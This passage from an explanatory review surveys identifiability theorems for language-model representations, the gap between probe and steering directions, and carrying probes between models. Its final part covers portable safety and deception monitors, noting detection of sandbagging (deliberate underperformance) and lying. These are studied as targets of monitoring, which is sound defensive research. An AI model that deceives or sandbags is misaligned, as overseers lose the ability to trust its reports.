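Suppose we replace every h by Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and every u_y by M⁻ᵀu_y, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. The scores stay the same, because

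(Mh)·(M⁻ᵀu_y) = hᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀu_y = h·u_y.

The probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same too, but the angles between hidden states change. For example, the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If M triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The output vector (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its scores with the two hidden states are still 4 and 2. So the training objective alone gives no reason to expect two models to have the same angles.

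Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is the only freedom left at the final layer, under strict conditions. Suppose two models of the same width d give exactly the same probabilities on every text. For any tokens a and b, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is h·(u_a − u_b), since the denominators cancel, and this number must be equal in both models. Now take d pairs of tokens and make their differences u_a − u_b the columns of a matrix, L_A for model A and L_B for model B. Then L_Aᵀh_A = L_Bᵀh_B, so

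h_B = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀh_A,

and one matrix relates the models' final hidden states on all texts. The proof needs L_A and L_B to be invertible, which requires at least d + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied output vectors. Language models have tens of thousands of tokens and usually a few thousand dimensions, so this is a mild condition.

As a check, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA. As they expected, the last layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. But the four models differ in width and make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

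Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed the conditions on width and on the variety of output vectors. Part of a hidden state may have no effect on the probabilities. For example, if the hidden states fill three dimensions but the differences between output vectors all lie in a plane, the component perpendicular to the plane doesn't affect the probabilities. Removing such parts from both the hidden states and the output vectors leaves what one might call the effective subspaces. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when their effective subspaces have the same dimension and are related by suitable invertible linear maps. Outside these subspaces, the hidden states can differ in any way, even nonlinearly.

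A model with 768 dimensions and one with 4,096 can therefore make identical predictions only if the larger one uses at most 768 dimensions to make them. If it uses more, the models' predictions differ on some inputs and the theorem doesn't apply. Marconato and colleagues also show that if one model has certain linear properties, every model with the same predictions has them too. One such property is that a linear probe can read off the answer the model would give to a question. This result also requires the relevant directions to lie in the effective subspaces. The models must share a vocabulary, and training leads to equal predictions only if both models have enough capacity to match the distribution of the training text exactly.

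Real models don't make identical predictions, and nearly identical predictions may not be enough to make their final hidden states similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies models whose predictions are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability over tokens, weighted by how probable they are. In one of its proofs, the divergence shrinks to zero as both models become certain of the same next token. Unlikely tokens then hardly affect the divergence, although the theorem of Roeder and colleagues depends on their probabilities as much as on those of likely tokens. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, summarise the result as showing that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out large differences between the final hidden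 states.

These theorems also cover only the final hidden state, while researchers mostly steer and probe in the middle layers. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for any layer that gives a rotation (plus a shift) instead of a general linear map. It assumes that training always produces the same outputs and that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Two training runs then agree up to a rotation with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The distortion must be very small to keep this bound small, because the square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in practice.

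They also measured the agreement between two training runs of Pythia-160M. When the map could only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, the average error was 0.219 times the diameter of the region the hidden states occupy. The error fell to 0.150 with the best rotation and common scale, and to 0.131 with the best linear map. The rotation thus achieved about 78% of the linear map's improvement over reordering and sign flips.

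### What normalisation fixes, and what it doesn't

Transformers normalise the hidden state before each block reads the residual stream. Without this step, the weights of later layers could absorb any invertible change to the hidden states. The common version, RMSNorm, computes n(h) = √d · h/‖h‖, which gives every hidden state the same length. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but the next weight matrix can absorb those factors.

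If a matrix M triples the first of two coordinates, hidden states along either axis still come out of normalisation the same as they would without M, because normalisation removes the extra length. A linear correction in the next layer would therefore have to leave both axes unchanged, and so do nothing. But M changes the hidden state (1, 1), which normalisation alone would leave as it is, to (3, 1), and normalisation then changes that to (1.34, 0.45). The correction would have to turn this back into (1, 1), so no linear correction works for all three hidden states.

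Murphy and Brostow (2026) give the general proof in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. If some matrix T satisfies n(Mh) = T n(h) for every h, then M⁻¹T multiplies each vector h by ‖h‖/‖Mh‖. A linear map that only rescales each vector must use the same factor for all of them. M therefore changes all lengths by the same factor, so it is a rotation times a scale. LayerNorm, an older version that first subtracts the average of the coordinates, also allows a shift along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but this shift doesn't affect the directions that Murphy and Brostow compare.

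So the angles within one model are not arbitrary, and comparing them between models is meaningful, but they need not be equal. Normalisation could fix the angle between the French and Spanish directions at 66 degrees in model A and 53 degrees in model B, and no rotation would remove the difference.

If two models of equal width made exactly the same predictions, one matrix would relate their final hidden states, by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. If both models also normalised these states to the same length, the matrix would have to preserve the length of every state that occurs. With varied enough texts, only a rotation does that. This argument does not cover models whose predictions are merely similar, or middle layers.

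### A test with one direction per word

Murphy and Brostow tested how well a rotation alone works in practice, using the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. For each word, the lens gives the direction at a chosen layer that most raises the word's score at the current position or later in the text.

The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which entry i of the final hidden state changes when entry j of the chosen layer's hidden state rises slightly. The lens adds up these effects over the current and all later positions and averages them over many texts. For a word t with output vector u_t, the lens direction is

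v_t = Jᵀu_t.

Adding a small vector δ to the hidden state changes the word's score by about v_t·δ, so a δ of a given length changes the score most when it points along v_t. If the layers in between left the hidden state unchanged, J would be the identity matrix and v_t would equal the output vector.

Murphy and Brostow computed these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model they tabulated the cosines between words, then compared the tables using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated models. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors alone scored 0.64.

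Much of the agreement comes from the output vectors, though the layers add some. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the layers of ten models with random ones and kept the trained output vectors, the score was still 0.57, because the residual stream carries the output vectors back through the layers almost unchanged. Shared word statistics explain little of the rest, since removing the effect of how often words occur together lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

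They then tested whether a rotation can map a direction it was not fitted on from one model to another. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they measured these side effects on about 2,500 other words. The table shows the rank correlation between the side effects of the mapped direction and those of the receiving model's own direction.

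| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after rescaling by each model's own variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation reaches about 92% of the linear map's correlation at both depths. This is a ratio of two correlations, so it isn't comparable with the recovery figures for refusal. On the main effect, the rotation did as well as the linear map. In late layers, both raised the log probability of the target word by 17.6, slightly more than the model's own direction did (17.3). But the added vectors were about as long as a typical hidden state's distance from the average. Vectors that long may produce the main effect even if their direction is somewhat wrong, so the side effects are a more sensitive test.

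The result also holds without the lens. When Murphy and Brostow used average hidden states for words instead of lens directions, the rotation reached 0.81 and the linear map 0.89, a similar ratio.

The second row of the table shows that most of the gap comes from differences in the models' variances. For this row, the procedure evens out the variance across A's directions, applies a rotation, and then gives the result B's pattern of variances. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the linear map does better because it rescales axes, not because it shears. However, rescaling some axes more than others also changes the angles between concepts, and any invertible linear map, including a shear, amounts to a rotation, a rescaling along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The result does show that the required rescaling can largely be predicted from each model by itself. The angles agree only approximately,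 and correcting for each model's variances brings the models closer together.

### When a rotation exists

Whether a rotation can map model A's directions onto model B's depends only on the dot products between all pairs of directions within each model. Let x₁, x₂, … be the words' directions in A and y₁, y₂, … those in B. If a rotation R and a scale c give yᵢ = cRxᵢ for every word, then yᵢ·yⱼ = c²xᵢ·xⱼ, because rotations preserve dot products.

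The converse also holds. Suppose that all the inner products match up to the factor c². The squared length of any weighted sum of directions depends only on their inner products, so

‖Σaᵢyᵢ‖² = c²‖Σaᵢxᵢ‖²

for any weights aᵢ. Sending each sum Σaᵢxᵢ to Σaᵢyᵢ/c is then a consistent rule that preserves lengths, which makes it a rotation between the two subspaces. In the same way, two triangles with equal sides differ only by a movement or a reflection.

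For lens directions, the inner products also predict the side effects of steering, because steering along v_s raises the score of word t in proportion to v_t·v_s/‖v_s‖. Two models therefore have the same predicted side effects, and their directions have the same relative lengths, exactly when a rotation and a scale relate those directions. So explaining why a rotation works means explaining why the models respond alike to steering. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on different views of one world recover the same relations among concepts, but they do not test this.

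The match is far from exact. In late layers, the cosines between words correlated at 0.76 between models. When each model was steered with its own lens directions, the side effects in two models correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for directions taken from average hidden states.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the lens, a first-order average that assumes effects grow in proportion to the push and are alike in all contexts. Within a single model, its predictions correlated at about 0.70 with the measured side effects. If the errors in two models were unrelated, we would expect their measured effects to correlate at roughly 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.70, or 0.37, even though their predictions correlate at 0.76. The low figure is therefore compatible with fairly similar geometry, but it also means the lens can't establish close agreement in behaviour.

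The directions also represent single words that every model in the comparison has to output. Concepts such as refusal or truth have no single output vector, so their directions may agree less well across models. In a smaller test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the hidden states of 6,000 isolated words and used it to transfer vectors for seven personality traits between four instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving models' own vectors. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar figure, 54%, for refusal with a linear map fitted on ordinary questions. Rotations also transferred word directions from language models to image classifiers never trained on text, but with only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions.

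### When should training produce matching axes?

Some training objectives rule out stretching. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one scene, while an extra term stops all the vectors from becoming identical. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) analyse a version in which this term makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, a property that is preserved by rotation but not by stretching an axis. They prove that separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if their pairs of views link the same states of the world equally often and the best solution is unique up to rotation.

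The uniqueness condition matters because, if both views always show exactly the same state, nothing in training links one state to another, and every arrangement of the states with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance is equally good. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) objects to one of the proofs because of such pairs. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as an inferior kind of JEPA, whose two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation, and expect it to align language with vision only partly. For two language models, the more relevant difference is that next-token prediction uses separate hidden states and output vectors, so M and its inverse transpose can cancel.

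Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, go further and ask when individual units should match. Their theorem concerns networks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as ReLU. Each ReLU unit creates a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero. If affine maps relate two networks exactly at two adjacent layers, each kink that matters in one network must have a counterpart in the other, because an affine map can't create or remove a kink. The units must therefore match except for their order and scale.

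The number of matches depends on how hard the task is. If every network of a given design needs at least m useful units in a layer to reach a certain loss, and the layer has d units, then at least m/d of them must match. For example, if a task needs 600 of 1,000 units, at least 60% must match. Another theorem shows that, for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, agreement at the last layer extends to the earlier ones.

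Language models fit these conditions poorly. The residual stream has no nonlinear function acting on each coordinate, so the theorem could apply at most to neurons inside the feedforward networks. Gurnee and colleagues found that few of these neurons match, even between GPT-2 models that differ only in seed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the models are neither minimal nor exactly related by affine maps. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions that allow small errors, but real models' errors may be too large for these versions to guarantee much.

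Matching axes can be combinations of units. Independent component analysis looks for axes along which a model's coordinates are as independent of each other as possible. When Nelson and colleagues applied it separately to their two runs of Pythia-160M, using the resulting axes closed 25% of the gap in error between reordering the original coordinates and applying the best rotation. The statistics of each run's hidden states are thus enough to find some shared axes, but finding most of the rotation still requires paired data.

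The content of the training data can determine whether two languages in a model share directions or only a subspace. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The hidden states for the answers lay in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace in both languages, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Removing one language's subspace destroyed the model's accuracy in the other. But the directions for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015.

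This is because addition doesn't determine which number is which. Since ka + kb = k(a + b), multiplying every number in one language by the same k leaves all the sums correct. Together with shifts, this gives 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers. Subtraction singles out zero, because a − a = 0 for every a. In models trained on subtraction alone, the cosine between the two directions for zero was 0.907, while other numbers stayed unaligned. When the models learned both to add and to pick the larger of two numbers, only one labelling remained possible, and the average cosine rose to 0.843. Adding a second copy of the addition task had no such effect.

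Probes also transferred better when the transformer had been trained on both tasks. A linear classifier trained on the frozen transformer in one language to detect sums equal to one was at chance in the other language if the transformer had learned only addition, and 73.5% accurate if it had learned both tasks. The probe needed no map because the two languages shared one model, but separately trained models would still need one. Riemenschneider and Frank predict that things and languages that appear rarely in natural text will align less reliably, because the text contains too few of their relations to others. Steering vectors for Latvian and other less common languages failed to transfer, which would fit this prediction, though the map may have caused that failure.

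## Do directions that detect a concept transfer better than directions that change it?

If one model's activations were an exact rotation of another's, researchers could use the same matrix to transfer both probes and steering vectors. Real models match only approximately, so probes and steering vectors need to be transferred differently. Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best changes behaviour, though researchers often steer with directions they found by training probes.

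### Why the best probe differs from the best steering vector

Suppose a researcher has hidden states for texts with a concept and texts without it. Let Δ be the difference between the two averages, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which describes how hidden states vary among texts of the same class. A probe w gives each text the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the difference large compared with the variance, so we maximise

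J(w) = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(wᵀΣw) Δ = (w·Δ) Σw.

Both brackets are numbers, so Σw must be parallel to Δ. The best direction, called the Fisher discriminant, is therefore w = Σ⁻¹Δ, up to length.

For example, if two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances 10 and 1, and Δ = (1, 1), then the Fisher discriminant is (0.1, 1). Its cosine with Δ is 1.1/(√1.01 · √2), or 0.77, so the two directions are about 39 degrees apart. If the classes are normally distributed, a probe along Δ has an AUC of 0.67 and a probe along the Fisher discriminant has an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

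The probe does better because it gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate. But the concept shifts both coordinates equally, so steering along (0.1, 1) leaves out most of the shift in the first one. A probe can also put weight on a coordinate the concept doesn't affect. If one coordinate contains the concept plus noise, and another contains only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering along that probe's direction therefore changes the noise-only coordinate too.

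How much a direction depends on the method used to find it varies by concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean-difference directions with those from probes trained by logistic regression, the most common method. For compassion, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 in a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, the average cosine was 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

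### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions from the probe to the mean difference:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, scaled to length one.

A small λ gives a direction adjusted for the covariance, and a large λ gives nearly the mean difference. Here λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the example above, τ is 5.5, and setting λ = τ reduces the angle to Δ from 39 to 22 degrees.

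They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and positive and negative Yelp reviews. They measured steering for truthfulness by the change in how much more likely the true answer was than the best false one, and for sentiment by the change in the odds of positive over negative words. A direction could seem to steer well only because it disrupts the model more, so they set each direction's strength to change next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount, measured by KL divergence.

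Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer towards truthfulness at all. The difference between probing and steering was clearest in Gemma, where the mean differences steered the model even though their AUC was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

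The assumption that only the component of a push along Δ changes behaviour explains much of this. Directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ, and the side-effect limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δ, which was too little to make up for the low cosine. Calculations based on this assumption predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

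It is less certain how much weaker steering is with a probe's direction than with the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but the probing used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect on sentiment.

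Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same split for two of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. On new kinds of text, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the mean difference was better at steering. For sycophancy, a mean difference was best at detection and a trained probe was best at steering. The mean difference used for steering was averaged over all the words, which probably weakened it, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word. The mean difference that detected sycophancy best used only the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it.

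The study's main measure of steering was also indirect. It recorded whether the model judged a steered transcript to be, for example, deceptive. Steering mostly had little effect on behaviour when the model wrote its own replies to new kinds of prompt. The study therefore supports a difference between probes and steering vectors, but provides less evidence about which direction changes what a model does.

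### Two rules for carrying a direction

Suppose an affine map takes model A's hidden states to model B's, so that h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so the offset b cancels and δ becomes Mδ in model B.

A probe is a scoring function, so the carried version should give B's hidden state the score that A's probe would give to A's state for the same text. This requires a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting it into A's score gives

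w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect how the probe ranks texts.

If N is the exact inverse of M, Nᵀ is the inverse transpose of M, which equals M when M is a rotation. The two rules agree on every direction, up to length, only if M is a rotation, with or without a uniform change of scale. Suppose instead that M triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The direction (1, 1) then becomes (3, 1) as a steering vector but (1/3, 1) as a probe, and these are 53 degrees apart. In A, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 with the probe (1, 1). In B, the states become (3, 0) and (0, 1). They both still score 1 with the correct probe, but they score 9 and 1 if the researcher converts the probe with the steering rule.

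A map between models of different widths has no exact inverse, so researchers fit a map in each direction separately or, as Chen and colleagues did, train the two together to undo each other. Sudakov and colleagues mapped the hidden state into the other model's space and applied that model's probe, which is equivalent to the transpose rule if the map is linear.

Probes can perform badly when carried by the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86–91% under the correct rule. Steering vectors did better under the steering rule in all 12 comparisons. A rotation carried probes about as well as the reverse map in 10 of the 12 comparisons and did clearly worse only for sentiment probes carried into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a rotation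 for steering.

### Carrying both between three models

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts unrelated to the concepts. They then used the maps to transfer each model's probe and mean difference to the other two models, and compared them with the target model's own. This gives 12 comparisons across truthfulness and sentiment. They also tested a direction for "unknown", built from questions that a model did or did not answer correctly in six attempts. Steering along this direction makes the model say "I don't know" more often, which they measured on questions where its wrong answers were inconsistent.

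| Share kept after transfer | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: AUC above chance | 81–91% | 86–91% | 89–96% |
| Mean difference: steering effect | 44–69% | 65–93% | 30–79% |
| Pairs in which the probe kept more | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Across truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more than the steering vector did in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count a pair as sharing only the probe if the transferred probe kept at least 80% and the steering vector less than 50%. Only one comparison met this standard. In two others, both kept at least 80%. The remaining nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering vector kept between 50% and 80%.

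The figures for probes also overstate how well they transfer, because AUC cannot exceed 1. Suppose the target model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, and the carried probe separates the classes only two thirds as well, measured in standard deviations. The carried probe's AUC is still about 0.90, so it keeps 84% of the AUC above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separation instead, carried probes kept 65–79% of it for truthfulness and sentiment, and kept more than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The three exceptions were all for sentiment. For "unknown", probes still kept more in all six pairs.

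How well steering transfers also depends on the choice of steering vector. At λ = 10τ, three of the six transferred truthfulness vectors steered about as well as the target's own vector at the same λ, while the other three had only 40–50% of its effect. Part of the loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. With only three models, each is in four of the six ordered pairs, so one unusual model can affect most of the results.

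Probes plausibly transfer more easily than steering vectors because several directions can often detect the same concept. A transferred probe can therefore be somewhat wrong and still rank most texts correctly, while a steering vector must move activations in a direction that the later layers respond to. But detection doesn't always transfer well. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction didn't on science questions.

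A transferred vector can also steer a model without pointing in the same direction as the model's own steering vector. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, but they kept 70–72% of that vector's steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector apparently lies along dimensions that have little to do with sentiment. Its cosine with a transferred vector can therefore understate what the models share.

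### Do models use what they share about correctness?

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, reports that language models share information about whether they will answer correctly but hardly use it. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy. Removing the probe's subspace changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions.

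The evidence for sharing is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, only about three percentage points below the probe's accuracy. The probe may have detected something simpler than correctness, such as the type of problem in the text. The paper also does not explain how a probe from one model was applied to another with hidden states of a different width.

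The 1.5% comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If every model was tested on all five, that makes 70 predictions, of which 1.5% is about one. Usama and Chang therefore relaxed the selection to problems that at least 10 models solved, and tested eight models on 60 to 100 problems each. The rate rose to 5.5%, ranging from 3% to 7%. They give no rate for removing random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 5.5% reflects correctness.

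The ablation could also have missed a signal that the models use, because it removed directions taken from a probe's weights, and these can differ from the directions that affect a model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes this problem in a probe for people's year of birth in Llama-2-7B, fitted by least squares on 8,000 prompts. Swapping the part of the hidden state along the probe's direction between two people had almost no effect on the predicted decade of birth. A direction trained directly on the effect of such swaps roughly halved the error, and it was 84.7 degrees away from the probe's direction. A probe with a well-chosen penalty on large weights was only 26.3 degrees away from the trained direction and worked almost as well.

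The failure follows from how least squares sets a probe's weights. On a principal component with variance s² and covariance c with the target, the weight is

c / (s² + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty. With limited data, even a component unrelated to the target has a small accidental covariance, typically about sσ/√n, where σ is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is then about σ/(s√n), which grows as the component's variance shrinks. The probe can end up dominated by directions along which the hidden state hardly varies, and removing those directions changes little. Emneby and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover logistic probes like the one Usama and Chang used. Usama and Chang did include a penalty, and the rate stayed below 2% when they varied it a thousandfold, but they did not choose it by testing interventions.

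The ablation was also narrow. A probe for a yes-or-no label has only one weight vector, so the removed subspace may have been little more than a line. Ying and colleagues still found new truth directions after removing the first. Usama and Chang don't report whether a new probe could detect correctness after the ablation. They removed the subspace at only one layer, so later layers may have rebuilt the information. They also tested only problems the model had solved, so they couldn't tell whether wrong answers would change.

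Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoided some of these problems by steering. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on number puzzles in which it could abandon a failed attempt and go back. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC reaching about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The team then steered at many layers and positions, using probe directions, mean differences and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently helped. In one of the best cases, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

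These results make it less likely that a better choice of direction would have changed Usama and Chang's finding, though the model was tiny. But a model could use a correctness signal even if steering with it doesn't improve the model's answers. A signal that an answer is probably wrong doesn't contain the right answer, which differs from problem to problem. The signal might instead affect when the model tries again or expresses doubt, and a test that counts changed answers could miss that.

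Models use some of the directions they share. The steering vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred between models changed behaviour, even though the maps between the models were fitted on unrelated text. A probe that transfers is weaker evidence of use, because it shows only that the second model's hidden states contain the information. For correctness, it is not well established either that models share a direction or that they don't use it. A better test would choose a direction by its effect on one model's behaviour, map it to another model, and compare the effect of removing it there with the effect of removing random directions.

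## Which interpretability and monitoring tools can be reused on another model?

A probe computes a single number from each hidden state, so reusing it requires less similarity between models than reusing a dictionary of thousands of labelled features. The table sorts the main tools by how much two models must share for a tool built on one to work on the other.

| Tool | What the models must share | Results so far |
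|---|---|---|
| A single probe or steering vector | The information the tool reads or changes, in linearly related form | Probes often keep 80–90% of their above-chance AUC; steering vectors vary more |
| A labelled dictionary of features | Thousands of features that respond to the same texts | Labels mostly hold in jointly trained dictionaries such as SharedSAE; separate SAEs match only in part |
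| A map between whole hidden states | Most of the information in the hidden states | Works for some groups of models, with some loss |
| A search for what one model has and another lacks | Enough to align the models, so that the remainder stands out | Finds some real differences among many false ones |

### Carrying a safety probe

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, carried probes without fitting a map. They ran every model on the same few hundred anchor texts and described each new text by how its hidden states relate to those of the anchors. Let g(x) be a model's hidden states for text x from all layers, joined into one long vector. For the i-th anchor aᵢ, they computed the angle

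rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 angles, one per anchor, whatever the model's width or depth, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. Rotating the hidden states at each layer doesn't change the angles, but stretching them unevenly does, so the method relies on the models having similar geometry.

One set of probes predicted whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's reply as unsafe. Another set predicted, 128 tokens into solving a math problem, whether the final answer would be correct. For each target, Bakker and Louizos used the source model whose probe had transferred best to the other source models. The table shows the average AUC.

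| Task | Native probe on hidden states | Native probe on angles | Carried probe on angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct mathematics solutions | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Some probes failed when transferred to another model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The transferred BeaverTails probe reached only 0.58 on the same model, but that figure is unreliable because a test set of 200 would contain ten or fewer unsafe replies. The newer models wrote unsafe replies to at most 5% of the prompts. Performance also fell when the data changed along with the model. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails and transferred to another model had an AUC of 0.65 on Toxic-chat.

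Llama-Guard sees only text, so these safety probes learned to reproduce a judgement that can be made from the reply alone. Detecting a lie that isn't evident from the text is a harder test. *Rift* (2026) used 48 neutral prompts as anchors to transfer a deception probe between model families, and reports that the probe worked even when a different prompt template produced the lies. The paper calls its evidence strongest across languages, where a probe trained on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. A perfect score suggests that these prompted lies were easy to detect, so it is weak evidence about lies that a model tells unprompted.

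A deception probe may also fail on new data from the model it was trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave heavy weight to directions that seemed to encode surface features of the training data. Restricting a probe to a few principal components made it nearly as good on three other datasets as probes trained on those datasets, but choosing the components is difficult. Having a language model choose them from example texts closed 78% of the gap on a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

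Bakker and Louizos describe ACT-ViT, a 2025 hallucination detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues. It applies one shared network to many models, but each new model needs its own trained adapter.

### What a lower AUC costs

The truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker transferred from one model to another kept 81–91% of the native probe's above-chance AUC. The loss is larger at the low false-alarm rates needed for a monitor that checks every request.

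Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmless and harmful requests, and harmful requests score d higher on average. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If harmless requests average zero, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the monitor detects a share Φ(d − 2.33) of harmful requests.

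| Above-chance AUC kept | AUC | d | Detected at 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate needed to detect half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (native) | 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 1% |
| 91% | 0.91 | 1.89 | 33% | 3% |
| 81% | 0.86 | 1.56 | 22% | 6% |

If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the native monitor catches about 500 of them and the transferred monitor catches 220 to 330, with each raising about 10,000 false alarms. To catch 500, the transferred monitor would raise three to six times as many false alarms.

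Real scores aren't exactly normal, but Duan (2026) found the same pattern in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which tested monitors on updated versions of the model they were built for. For harmfulness monitors, AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, while the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also consider ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study of Anthropic's models, they used a version of AUC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

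### One adapter for each model

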